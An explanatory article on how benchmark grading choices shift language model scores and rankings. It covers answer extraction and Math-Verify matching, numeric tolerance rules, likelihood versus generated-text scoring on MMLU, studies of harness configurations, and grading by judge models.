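Hugging Face first noticed the problem because Qwen models scored far below the figures their developers reported. It wrote a new grader, Math-Verify, which recognises more ways of presenting an answer and can compare sets, intervals and matrices. In February 2025, Hugging Face used Math-Verify to regrade every model on the leaderboard.

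Scores rose by an average of 4.66 points, or 61 problems, but the gains varied widely between models. Qwen models more than doubled their scores. DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, because they usually put answers in a box and the old grader couldn't read boxes. If the new grader missed no correct answers and neither grader accepted wrong ones, a tripled score means the old grader had a false-negative rate of two thirds.

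Average scores rose most in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), and some models gained nearly 90 points in one of these subjects. Hugging Face attributes these gains to the many algebra answers that are sets or matrices. That is plausible, but the new grader changed how answers are extracted, converted and compared all at once, and the published results don't show how much each change contributed.

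Nvidia's AceMath models led the new top 20 on MATH-Hard, and nearly all the models behind them were derived from Qwen. On the overall leaderboard, which combined MATH-Hard with other tests, the top four stayed the same, while some models rose by 200 places or more. With 3,751 models on the board, many must have had nearly identical averages, so a few points could move a model past hundreds of others.

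### Two scorers and one set of responses

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to separating extraction from matching. The same team had tested boxed answers against "Answer:" lines on Qwen3, and noticed that two scorers disagreed by about 20 points on the same MATH-500 responses. One was Math-Verify, and the other was the team's extended version of a script that comes with a training dataset. For the 2026 paper, the team regraded eight responses per problem from each of two models with three scorers. The first reads only an "Answer:" line and compares normalised text. The second also reads boxes but compares text in the same way. The third is Math-Verify.

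| Model and test | "Answer:" line, text | "Answer:" line or box, text | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.6% | 78.2% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.1% | 71.7% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.0% | 73.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.1% | 76.7% | 80.0% |

For the 8B model on MATH-500, reading boxed answers adds 59.6 points, and switching to Math-Verify adds another 18.2. For the 14B model, the gains are 36.7 and 22.8 points. The team's own script already read boxed answers, so the switch to Math-Verify accounts for the original gap of about 20 points. The team attributes the gain from Math-Verify to symbolic equivalence and gives examples of answers that only Math-Verify accepted, such as 2√2 for √8 and 0.5 for 1/2.

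Math-Verify also has its own extraction rules, so part of the second step could come from finding more answers. Results on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) suggest that this part is small. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so there is little need for symbolic checking, and Math-Verify adds only 2.5 and 3.3 points there.

In the previous section, Qwen3 models scored much lower when told to end with an "Answer:" line, and the team suspected that the instruction made them reason worse. The new runs used a similar instruction, and Math-Verify still found correct answers in 96% of the 8B model's responses. Strict grading is therefore the more likely cause of most of the earlier drop, though other settings may have differed between the two experiments.

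The scorer affects which model scores higher. On MATH-500, the 14B model leads by 16.5 points under the first scorer but trails by 6.4 under the second and by 1.8 under Math-Verify. On AIME 2024, it trails under the first scorer and leads under the other two.

The choice of scorer also changed whether a training method appeared to help. The team had trained both models to reason more briefly, and the trained models also wrote plainer answers, such as 1/2 without typesetting commands. On MATH-500, the trained 8B model scored 7.6 points higher than the original with the second scorer but 3.4 points lower with Math-Verify. Part of that apparent decline was another extraction failure, because some responses now ended with "Answer:" and a plain word or letter, which Math-Verify could not extract by default.

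When the team added a second pass for such answers, the trained 8B model gained 3.2 points and the trained 14B model gained 5.5, while the original models gained at most 0.7. With this correction, the 8B model scores slightly lower after training and the 14B model slightly higher. Under the default Math-Verify, both had appeared to lose more than 3 points.

### Which models lose points at which step

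Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, the largest study of this kind, measured extraction and matching losses separately for 36 open models on 15 tasks. They told every model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer, then used a text pattern to extract whatever followed that label. On multiple-choice questions, the extracted text had to match the correct letter exactly, while Math-Verify checked the mathematics answers.

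To find out which responses were correct, the team gave each one to a judge model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, together with the question and the key. Eleven people checked a sample of 3,212 judgements and agreed with 97.5% of them. The table shows the difference in percentage points between scores from the automatic rules and scores based on the judge's labels. The changes in rank are averages over six multiple-choice tests or five mathematics tests.

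| Model | Tests | Extraction | Matching | Total | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −0.5 | −23.3 | −23.8 | Down 17.6 |
| Qwen-3 14B | Multiple choice | −0.7 | −18.6 | −19.3 | Down 13.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Multiple choice | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | Up 4.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | Multiple choice | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | Up 1.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Mathematics | −2.6 | −7.7 | −10.3 | Up 2.8 |
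| Gemma-3 27B | Mathematics | −1.1 | −9.7 | −10.8 | Up 0.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −29.0 | −1.4 | −30.4 | Down 13.3 |

Qwen-3 32B fell almost 18 places on multiple choice, and matching accounted for nearly all of the drop. The model wrote "Final answer:" as requested, but often followed it with something other than a bare letter. An ending such as "Final answer: C) 18 dollars" would presumably pass extraction and then fail exact match. The model lost 38.6 points and 26 places on GPQA, but 5.8 points and one place on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

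Llama-3 70B, by contrast, loses almost nothing on multiple choice but falls 13 places in mathematics, because the pattern found no answer in many of its responses. On the MATH dataset, extraction failed for 92% of its responses, and the model lost 73 points. The 2,048-token limit can't explain much of the loss, even if it cut some responses short, because the loss counts only responses that the judge accepted as correct, and the judge would rarely accept one that stopped before giving an answer.

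Matching lowered the MATH scores of most of the larger models by similar amounts, so their ranks changed little. The three larger Gemma-3 models, the four larger Qwen-3 models and Phi-4 14B each lost between 24 and 27 points, and none moved more than four places.

The judge's errors are far too rare to explain losses of 24 or 30 points. Small changes in rank are less certain, since the team reports the judge's agreement with people for each task but not for each model. Some models also change rank only because other models' scores change. Gemma-3 27B, for example, rises almost five places on multiple choice though its own score barely changes.

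The team also trained a small classifier, the "BERT" of the title, to decide whether an answer is correct. Using it only when the pattern had found no answer raised agreement with the reference labels on multiple choice from 88.8% to 90.5%, while using it to grade every response raised agreement to 97.7%. Better extraction alone would therefore have fixed only a small part of the problem, which supports the division between the two steps.

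### One library with different settings

Math-Verify gave surprisingly different results in the two studies. It marked 96% of Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 answers correct in one, but in the other it rejected a quarter or more of many models' responses to MATH even though they were right. One rejected response ended with "Final answer:" and a boxed 45, which matched the key. The two harnesses probably called the library differently.

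An audit of four checkers shows how much such settings can matter. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 answer keys in ways that cannot change their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop or writing a fraction differently. A checker that rejects such a rewrite is wrong by construction, so the test needs no human graders. Xin counted only the kinds of rewriting each checker is meant to handle.

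| Checker | Rewrites accepted |
|---|---|
| Text comparison after normalisation | 95.2% |
| Exact match, then tolerance, then SymPy | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default setting for typeset formulas | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, setting for plain expressions | 53.8% |

The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. With the default setting, 93% of the errors came from spaces and punctuation, mostly a full stop or a line break at the end of an answer. The checker in the second row never rejected a rewrite it could parse, but it crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. A harness that counts a missing verdict as a wrong answer would penalise models for the checker's crashes.

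Simple text comparison did best in this audit, although it did worse than Math-Verify on real responses from Qwen3. The audit gives many points for handling full stops and spaces, and few for recognising that √8 equals 2√2. Xin points out that models don't produce these variations at the rates used in the test, and doesn't estimate the effect on any model's score. The audit is stronger evidence that settings matter than that one checker beats another.

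Other research also finds that most errors by rule-based checkers are rejections of right answers, and that they seldom accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of graders used in training, reports that they recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. At least 99% of the answers they accept in mathematics are correct. If a model gets half the questions right and the checker rejects 10% of its correct answers, this means the checker accepts fewer than 1% of its wrong ones. In one audit covered by the review, 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

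Some answers are hard to check even with good settings. According to *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), Math-Verify handles small differences in notation but has trouble with ranges made of separate pieces and with questions that have several valid tuples as answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and a judge model disagreed. Because the collection includes only disagreements, it can show where symbolic checking fails but not how often.

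### Changing one clause at a time

Numeric answers raise the further question of how close is close enough. Gull and colleagues give an unusually precise rule. Let y be the key, ŷ the model's answer, and u(x) one unit in the last digit that a number x displays. The factor c allows for a different unit of measurement, such as millimetres instead of metres. The answer is correct if, for some permitted c,

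|cŷ − y| ≤ max(0.002|y|, min(c·u(ŷ), 0.01|y|), u(y))

An answer may differ from the key by up to 0.2%, by one unit in the key's last digit, or by one unit in the answer's last digit up to 1% of the key. The 1% limit prevents imprecise answers from passing. Without it, a model that answered "3" when the key was 3.45 would get full credit, because the difference is less than one unit in the answer's last digit.

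The rule also ignores plus and minus signs, because engineers use different conventions. One may record a beam's downward deflection as positive and another as negative. To test each of these choices, the team changed one clause of the rule, regraded all 24,750 responses from eleven models, and compared the new ranking with the original.

| Change | Marks affected | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Signs must match | 310 lowered | 0.782 |
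| Questions that prescribe digits accept the usual tolerance | 136 raised | 0.917 |
| No maximum for the answer's last digit | 63 raised | 0.964 |
| Partial credit in proportion to the parts answered correctly | 90 changed | 1.000 |

Requiring answers to have the right sign changes only 1.3% of the marks but reverses the order of 6 of the 55 pairs of models. GLM-5.3-Flash loses 76 marks and drops from fourth place to sixth, while Qwen3-235B loses four. The top models' scores are so close that a change of 3 points is enough to reorder them. None of the six pairs had a statistically significant difference in their original scores, so their order was already unreliable.

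Ignoring signs gives full credit to a model that actually gets the direction of a force wrong. The team therefore also tried a rule that ignores the sign only where it is a matter of convention, along with several other refinements. No model's score changed by more than 0.8 points, and only two models, which had been 0.02 points apart, swapped places. Most of the 310 marks lost under the strict rule must have been for answers that followed a different convention.

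Changing the general tolerance affected the ranking less than changing the treatment of signs. Halving the tolerance swapped one pair of models and doubling it swapped two, and again none of these pairs had differed significantly. An evaluator who varied only the tolerance would have concluded that the ranking barely depends on the matching rule.

### Replacing open questions with a list of options

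Equivalence is harder to define when answers are phrases. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises. It asked each question once on its own and once with the relevant rule in the prompt, and graded answers by exact match. If a model was wrong both times, the benchmark counted this as a failure of reasoning, since the second prompt contained the rule.

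An early version recorded 168 such failures among 3,042 pairs of answers. Epstein read them by hand and found that many were correct answers written differently from the key. One model had written "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", and another had used a dash instead of a hyphen in "2-6". Nine questions with free-text answers accounted for 107 of the failures. Epstein gave these questions a fixed list of options and reran every model on them. Failures on the nine questions fell from 107 to 16, and every model's overall score without the rule rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points.

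A program that normalised answers by ignoring capitals, underscores, types of dash and leading articles would have matched far fewer to the key, only 25 of the 107. Most of the others were paraphrases, which a person or a judge model has to recognise.

But offering options also makes a question easier. A model may recognise an answer that it could not have produced, and random guessing now succeeds up to a quarter of the time on the converted fields. On one question, the share of models that answered correctly without the rule rose from 0% to 96%. Epstein acknowledges that the data can't show how much of the improvement came from fairer grading and how much from an easier task. The conversion also put the top two models clearly ahead of the inexpensive Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had been statistically indistinguishable from every more expensive model with a higher score.

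A matching rule cannot correct a wrong key. One question in AusClinBench asked how long a teenager should receive preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The key came from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. The benchmark therefore marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current answer and 8 right for giving the outdated one. A more lenient comparison would not have helped, because the two answers give different durations.

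### When a lenient rule is the wrong one

Nearly all the errors so far came from rules that were too strict, but accepting any answer with the right value is too lenient when a question tests the answer's form. The grading instructions in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treat 2/4 as equal to 1/2 and x² − 1 as equal to (x − 1)(x + 1), which is sensible for most problems. However, if the task is to reduce 2/4 to lowest terms or to factor x² − 1, a model could copy the expression from the question and, under a literal reading of these instructions, get full marks.

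The same difficulty occurs in MATH-Hard. One of the responses that the old leaderboard grader rejected gives a perimeter of 14 + 7√2 inches "in simplest radical form". A grader that compares only values would also accept 14 + √98, which is the same length but not in simplest form. In the duck problem, it could even accept (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 from a model that set up the problem correctly but didn't do the arithmetic.

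A tolerance that suits measurements can likewise be wrong for counts. One of the checkers in Xin's audit accepts any number within 0.01% of the key, so it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. In the audit, it accepted every off-by-one answer for keys of 10,000 or more and rejected every one for smaller keys. Testing it only on keys below 10,000 would not reveal the problem.

Precision can also be part of the task. Gull and colleagues have 17 question templates that state how to round. For example, an answer about how much stock to order must be a whole number of units, because a fraction of a unit can't be ordered. For these templates, the grader accepts only the exact digits, without the usual tolerance. Among the five strongest models, 38 of the 126 answers marked incorrect were within 0.2% of the key but did not have the required digits. These answers would have been counted as correct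 if the usual tolerance applied to every question.

Even a careful grading rule can be too lenient on one question and too strict on another in the same benchmark. For a question about waiting times, the key was 3.45 minutes and a model answered 3.44. The grader accepted this because the two differ by only one unit in the last digit. Two experts rejected it because the unrounded result, 3.4475, rounds to 3.45. For a question about a digital signal, the key was cos(15πn/8) and a model answered cos(πn/8). The two are equal for every whole number n, and both experts marked the answer correct, but the grader compared the numbers in the formulas and gave only partial credit.

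## Reading a multiple-choice answer from text or from probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. Likelihood scoring takes a multiple-choice answer directly from these probabilities, so it needs no extraction rule and has no parse failures. It also works for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. But different versions of likelihood scoring can select different options for the same model and question.

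### One question, four answers

Option A in the multiple-choice version of the duck problem could be reworded as "32 dollars, from all 16 eggs". If the model is allowed to generate text, it might finish with "The answer is C".

In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:". The harness compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and picks the most likely letter. It ignores all other tokens, even if the most likely next token is a word such as "Janet".

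Option-text scoring usually leaves the options out of the prompt. The harness adds the text of each option to the question in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it. For a prompt x and an option made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, the log-likelihood is

ℓ = log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each additional token lowers this sum, so short options have an advantage. Length normalisation corrects for this by dividing ℓ by the number of tokens or characters. Dividing by tokens ranks the options by the geometric mean of their token probabilities, shown in the last column below. All probabilities in the table are invented.

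| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the text | Probability of the text | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. 32 dollars, from all 16 eggs | 4% | 7 | 0.16% | 40% |
| B. 26 dollars | 12% | 2 | 2.25% | 15% |
| C. 18 dollars | 9% | 2 | 4% | 20% |
| D. 9 dollars | 5% | 2 | 6.25% | 25% |

The generated text gives C, which is correct. Letter scoring selects B, option-text scoring selects D, and option-text scoring with length normalisation selects A. Option A is long, and it wins after normalisation because its later words are easy to predict from the earlier ones.

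*Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports that dividing an option's log-probability by its number of characters often gave higher accuracy than dividing by its number of tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning. Another correction subtracts the log-probability of the option's text without the question, so that common phrases aren't chosen just because they are common.

### Whether the model sees the options

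Letter scoring and option-text scoring also give the model different input. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 22 open models, normalising the option-text scores for length. On MMLU, average accuracy was 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with option texts. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with option texts.

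The team attributes this to the kind of task. Continuing a passage resembles what a model does in its initial training, whereas a question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without the options. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found a related problem when they showed four models one option at a time and asked them to score it from 0 to 100. Of their 1,140 MMLU questions, 78 had an option such as "all of the above", which a model can't judge without seeing the others. On those questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than when the models saw all the options together.

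Letter scoring fails in a different way if the letter isn't the next thing the model would write. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 77.2% when generating text without worked examples, 75.2% when generating text with five, and 75.8% with letter scoring on a plain prompt. But when Verma wrapped the prompt in a chat template, the markup that separates a user's messages from the model's replies, letter scoring gave 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The corresponding gap between the two methods was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. A leaderboard that used letter scoring with mismatched prompts like this would penalise some model families far more than others.

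Some comparisons have to mix methods because companies that sell access to closed models often don't reveal the probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a benchmark of higher mathematics, therefore uses length-normalised likelihood scoring for open models and generated text for closed ones. A gap between an open and a closed model on such a benchmark may partly reflect the scoring method.

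### The 2023 discrepancy on MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B, the top model at the time, scored much lower on MMLU there than in its developers' paper. To find out why, Hugging Face ran the comparison of three implementations mentioned in the first section. The original code, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, used letter scoring. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, had the model generate the letter. The leaderboard used a harness from the research group EleutherAI. This harness listed the options in the prompt and compared the probability of each letter together with its full option text.

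| Model | Generated letter (HELM) | Letter scoring (original) | Letter and option text (EleutherAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.636 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.584 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.471 | 0.470 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.339 | 0.351 | 0.342 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.278 | 0.254 | 0.350 |
| RedPajama-7B | 0.275 | 0.269 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.262 | 0.333 |

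LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 0.637 to 0.571 under HELM but trailed it by 0.488 to 0.527 under the EleutherAI harness. No model's score differed by more than 2.4 points between generating a letter and comparing letter probabilities. The ranking changed when the probabilities also covered the option text. LLaMA-65B's score then fell by 15 points and Falcon-40B's by only 4, while the three weakest models gained 6 to 8. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38 points to 19. The prompts also differed in small ways, such as whether they named the subject, so the scoring method may not explain all of the change.

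EleutherAI's contributors changed their harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rescore the leaderboard. The change made the scores comparable with published ones, but Hugging Face did not call letter scoring the best method. Letter scoring compares only four tokens, so a model can get credit for ranking the right letter highest even if it would have written an unrelated word. Hugging Face suspected that this helps weak models too much.

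### Shifts of up to eight places

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya et al., 2024) tests how much small changes to MMLU alter a ranking of 11 open models. Compared with the initial ranking, which used letter scoring, changing the scoring method, the labels or the order of the options moved models by up to eight places.

Llama-2-7B-chat rose eight places, from tenth to second, when the team put every correct answer in position B, because the model tends to choose B. The move did not come from a change of scoring method. In the published scores, Llama-2-7B rises even further, from last place to first, when every correct answer is in position A. No real test puts every correct answer in the same position, so these results mainly show how strongly some models prefer a letter.

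Changing only the scoring method had a smaller but still considerable effect. When the team hid the options and used length-normalised option texts, 13 of the 55 pairs of models changed order, a Kendall's tau of 0.53. The largest move was five places, by Yi-6B, which dropped from third to eighth. With the options visible and their texts scored, which the team calls hybrid scoring, 8 pairs changed order (tau 0.71). On ARC-Challenge, the difference between letters and hidden options affected only 4 pairs. (Alzahrani and colleagues define their agreement measure as tau rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but their printed values match the ordinary tau for their scores.)

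Scores on MMLU ranged from 42% to 73% with letter scoring but from 40% to 49% with hidden options. When 11 models fall within nine points, small differences in how each model responds to the scoring method are enough to change their order. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring because it reduces the preference for particular letters, though they acknowledge that it doesn't make rankings fully robust.

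The best method may also depend on model size. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared setups for judging base models during training in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* They looked for scores that rise steadily with training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. For models with 2 billion parameters, option texts did best on these criteria and letters did worst, since models this small haven't yet learned to answer with a letter. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, letters did considerably better than they had for the smaller models.

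The choice between scoring answer letters and scoring option texts can affect which training data a developer selects. In one example, two setups disagreed on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs among six small Norwegian models (Kendall's tau of −0.6). The setups also normalised and averaged results differently, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the use of letters or option texts alone.

### Twelve models under 26 configurations

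The most detailed study of this question, *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, August 2026), ran 12 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 3,679 questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Every model answered every question under 26 configurations of the harness. Twenty-four configurations combined four prompt templates with six orders of the options and read the answer from generated text. The other two left the options out of the prompt and read the answer from the length-normalised probabilities of the option texts.

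In the reference configuration, the options are labeled with letters and kept in their original order, and the answer is read from generated text. Gemma4-31B ranks first in this configuration with 88.0%, but its score ranges from 31% to 89% across the 26 configurations. Four models rank first under at least one configuration, and eight reach the top three. Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and each of the others averages 0.42, which means that about 29% of the 66 model pairs switch order on average. The lowest tau is −0.09.

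| Configurations | First place | Winner's score | Lead in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops (6) | Gemma4-31B in all 6 | 87–89% | 158–206 |
| Letters in brackets (6) | Gemma4-31B in all 6 | 81–82% | 187–240 |
| Letters with a longer instruction (6) | Gemma4-31B in 4, Qwen3-14B in 2 | 74–75% | 7–27 |
| Digits (6) | Qwen3-14B in all 6 | 60–63% | 91–292 |
| Option-text likelihood (2) | Llama3.3-70B in 1, Mixtral-8x7B in 1 | 61% | 1 and 3 |

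Replacing the letters with digits changed the leader under all six option orders, and by wide margins. The two winners under likelihood scoring led by one and three questions, so which of them came first is largely chance. Mixtral's place in contention is more surprising, since it ranks 11th of 12 under the reference configuration. Gemma4-31B, meanwhile, falls to ninth and tenth.

Parupudi also varied the option order, prompt format and scoring method one at a time, keeping the other two at the reference setting, and counted the questions that models answered correctly under every variant. On average, the models answered 75% of the questions correctly under the reference configuration. Of all questions, 60% stayed correct across option orders, 40% across prompt formats and 31% across scoring methods. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most. However, the likelihood configurations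 also remove the options from the prompt, so the 31% reflects both changes.

TruthfulQA is flawed in this study because the software put the correct answer first in all 679 questions under the original order. Parupudi repeated the analysis without these questions. The average tau was nearly the same, at 0.41, but only three models reached first place.

### Do unstable questions decide the ranking?

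Parupudi's central claim is that the order of neighbouring models on the leaderboard comes from the questions on which they are least reliable. A question is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all of them. Neighbouring models are practically tied on the questions that are stable for both. On these questions, five of the 11 pairs have identical results, four differ on one question, and in the other two the differences cancel out. The remaining, unstable questions account for an average of 95.7% of the gap between neighbours.

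The figure is less striking because few questions are stable. Each pair has between 72 and 336 of them, and the average of 154 is about 4% of the test. If every question contributed equally to the gaps, the unstable ones would account for about 96%, almost exactly what Parupudi found. Pooling the questions of all pairs raises the unstable share to 99.7%, so stable questions do separate neighbours less than their number would suggest.

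But the definition of stability makes this likely. For a stable question to separate two models, one must get it right all 26 times and the other must get it wrong all 26 times. If the second model guesses independently each time, the chance that it is always wrong is 0.75²⁶, about 0.06%. Real guesses are not independent, so the true figure will be higher, but a question that only one of the models can answer will still often count as unstable. Parupudi argues that unstable questions aren't simply the hard ones, since a question that a model always gets wrong counts as stable, but this doesn't address questions on which a model guesses.

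Parupudi's own results include a better measure, the number of configurations that reverse a pair.

| Neighbours under the reference | Gap | Share of gap from unstable questions | Configurations that reverse the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B over Llama3.2-3B | 8.2 points | 100% | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-4B | 5.2 points | 100% | 1 of 26 |
| Gemma4-31B over Llama3.3-70B | 4.8 points | 99.4% | 8 of 26 |
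| Gemma4-12B over Qwen3-14B | 0.1 points | 66.7% | 21 of 26 |

Mixtral beats Llama3.2-3B under every configuration, yet its entire lead comes from unstable questions. Gemma4-12B and Qwen3-14B change places under most configurations, yet the share of their gap that comes from unstable questions is the lowest of any pair. The 95.7% therefore doesn't show that the order of neighbouring models is arbitrary. Still, their order often depends on the harness, since seven of the 11 pairs change order under at least ten configurations.

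### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

Parupudi's harness allowed eight tokens per answer and marked an answer wrong if it found no letter or digit, so a model that began with an explanation could be cut off before stating its choice. The extraction rule also converted the output to capitals and looked for a standalone letter, so it could read the article "a" as option A.

This matters for the change from letters to digits. The letter template ended with "Answer with the letter only", while the digit template ended with "Answer (1-4)" and didn't ask for the digit only. The best score fell from about 88% with letters to about 62% with digits. Some models may have chosen wrong answers more often with digits, but others may have started explaining their answers and hit the limit. The published analysis can't distinguish these cases. Parupudi recorded how often each question produced an unreadable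 answer but left separating wrong answers from unreadable ones to future work.

If unreadable answers explain most of the drop, Qwen3-14B may have taken first place because it was more likely to reply with a bare digit. The harness would still have changed the ranking, but through a mismatch between a prompt and an extraction rule, which an evaluator can fix.

### Likelihood scoring of chat models

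Parupudi defends the two likelihood configurations on the grounds that widely used evaluation software applies likelihood scoring by default, and cites research in which chat models' poorly calibrated probabilities still predicted correct answers. Critics can reply that people use a chat model by reading the text it writes, and that its later training is meant to improve that text.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the critics in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They turned the options of 88,910 questions into statements. For the duck problem, one such statement would be "Janet earns 18 dollars a day". They then checked whether each of 95 models gave the true statement the highest probability, and separately asked the model to choose an option. Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with model size and hardly changed with instruction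 training. Accuracy on the prompted questions rose steeply with size, and instruction training helped it overtake accuracy on the statements at a smaller model size.

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different properties and that evaluators shouldn't treat them as interchangeable. In a control with 51 models, likelihood scoring behaved much like prompted answering when the prompt included the question and options. The doubt therefore applies mainly to methods that leave the options out of the prompt, as Parupudi's likelihood configurations do. Similarly, *Punching Above Their Weight* reports that models trained to output the correct label were consistently less accurate when used to rank the option texts.

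The first places of Llama3.3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B in Parupudi's study therefore matter little to someone choosing a chat model. Without the two likelihood configurations, either Gemma4-31B or Qwen3-14B ranks first, depending on whether the format uses letters or digits.

### Models that reason before answering

Parupudi's results may not carry over to models that reason at length. The study limited answers to eight tokens, so even models that can write out their thinking had to answer immediately. Likelihood scoring also leaves no room for reasoning, because it uses the probabilities right after the question. A harness could let a model reason first and then compare the probabilities of the answer letters, as in the restated-answer method described earlier, but none of Parupudi's 26 configurations does this. Bondielli and colleagues excluded reasoning models.

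Reasoning could make answers depend less on how the options are presented, since a model that has already calculated an answer, such as 18 dollars, only needs to find the matching label. The evidence is mixed. Hanna and Feng rotated the options of each MMLU question and counted how often the model's choice changed. When they asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason before answering, the share of questions on which its choice changed fell from 20% to 13%. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share stayed near 54%, although accuracy rose by 6.5 points.

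However, Llama's bias toward particular answer positions almost disappeared. The changes in its answers no longer favoured one position, so they should largely cancel out in the total score. A ranking depends on total scores, so it could be stable even if many individual answers are not. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark that includes images and tests models with and without a thinking mode, shuffling the options changed accuracy by only 0.33 points and left the ranking unchanged.

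Neither study varied the labels or the scoring method as Parupudi did, and Hanna and Feng used ordinary chat models and asked them to reason. Parupudi does not claim that the effects would be as large for leading commercial models, whose ranking may be more stable. A direct test would repeat the letter and digit prompts with a limit of thousands of tokens, give both prompts the same instruction, and count unreadable answers separately.

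## Grading by another language model

Extraction and matching rules fail when a model phrases its answer in a way the programmer did not foresee, and likelihood scoring needs a list of options. A judge model avoids both problems because it reads the response much as a human marker would. For example, it can recognise "the entire limb" and "entire_limb" as the same answer. But judge models also make errors, and the evaluator must choose the model and its instructions.

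### What the judge receives and returns

The harness sends the judge the tested model's response, the answer from the key and usually the question, with instructions for comparing the response with the answer. The last-number rule failed on "Janet makes 18 dollars a day from 9 eggs", but a judge given the correct answer should find the 18 and return "correct". The question also helps, for instance by showing whether (3, 5) is a point or an unordered pair of solutions.

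A judge with an answer key doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Fiedler's judge, described in the first section, had no key and accepted more than 60% of the wrong responses.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects, uses a language model to judge every answer. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) specifies OpenAI's o3-mini-2025-01-31 as the judge. It extracts the final answer, compares it with the key, and must return its result as JSON. Scale AI warns that a different judge or prompt could cause small differences in borderline cases, such as how precise a number must be, and asks evaluators to document both.

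Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, currently grades HLE-Diamond with the official judge prompt but a newer judge model, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

| Benchmark | Judge and reasoning effort | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Scale AI's leaderboard | o3-mini | Whether the answer matches the key |
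| HLE-Diamond | GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | Whether the answer matches the key |
| AA-Omniscience, factual questions | GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | Correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted |
| GDP.pdf, questions about long documents | GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | Pass or fail on each criterion |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | GPT-4.1 | Rubric score |

Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its judge and also gives models the documents in a different form than Artificial Analysis does. Artificial Analysis therefore warns that the two companies' scores are not directly comparable. For HealthBench, Artificial Analysis uses a much older judge than for its other three benchmarks in the table, presumably to keep new scores comparable with old ones.

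A judge model doesn't entirely remove the extraction problem, because software still has to read the verdict. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that its judge confused letters with "true" and "false" on one set of questions. The researchers corrected the mismatch before calculating the scores.

### Which way judges err

As the section on matching showed, rules for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured these rejections on 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. Rule-based checkers rejected 14% of the right answers on average, and 22% on a harder dataset. They also rejected a larger share of the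 right answers from stronger models.

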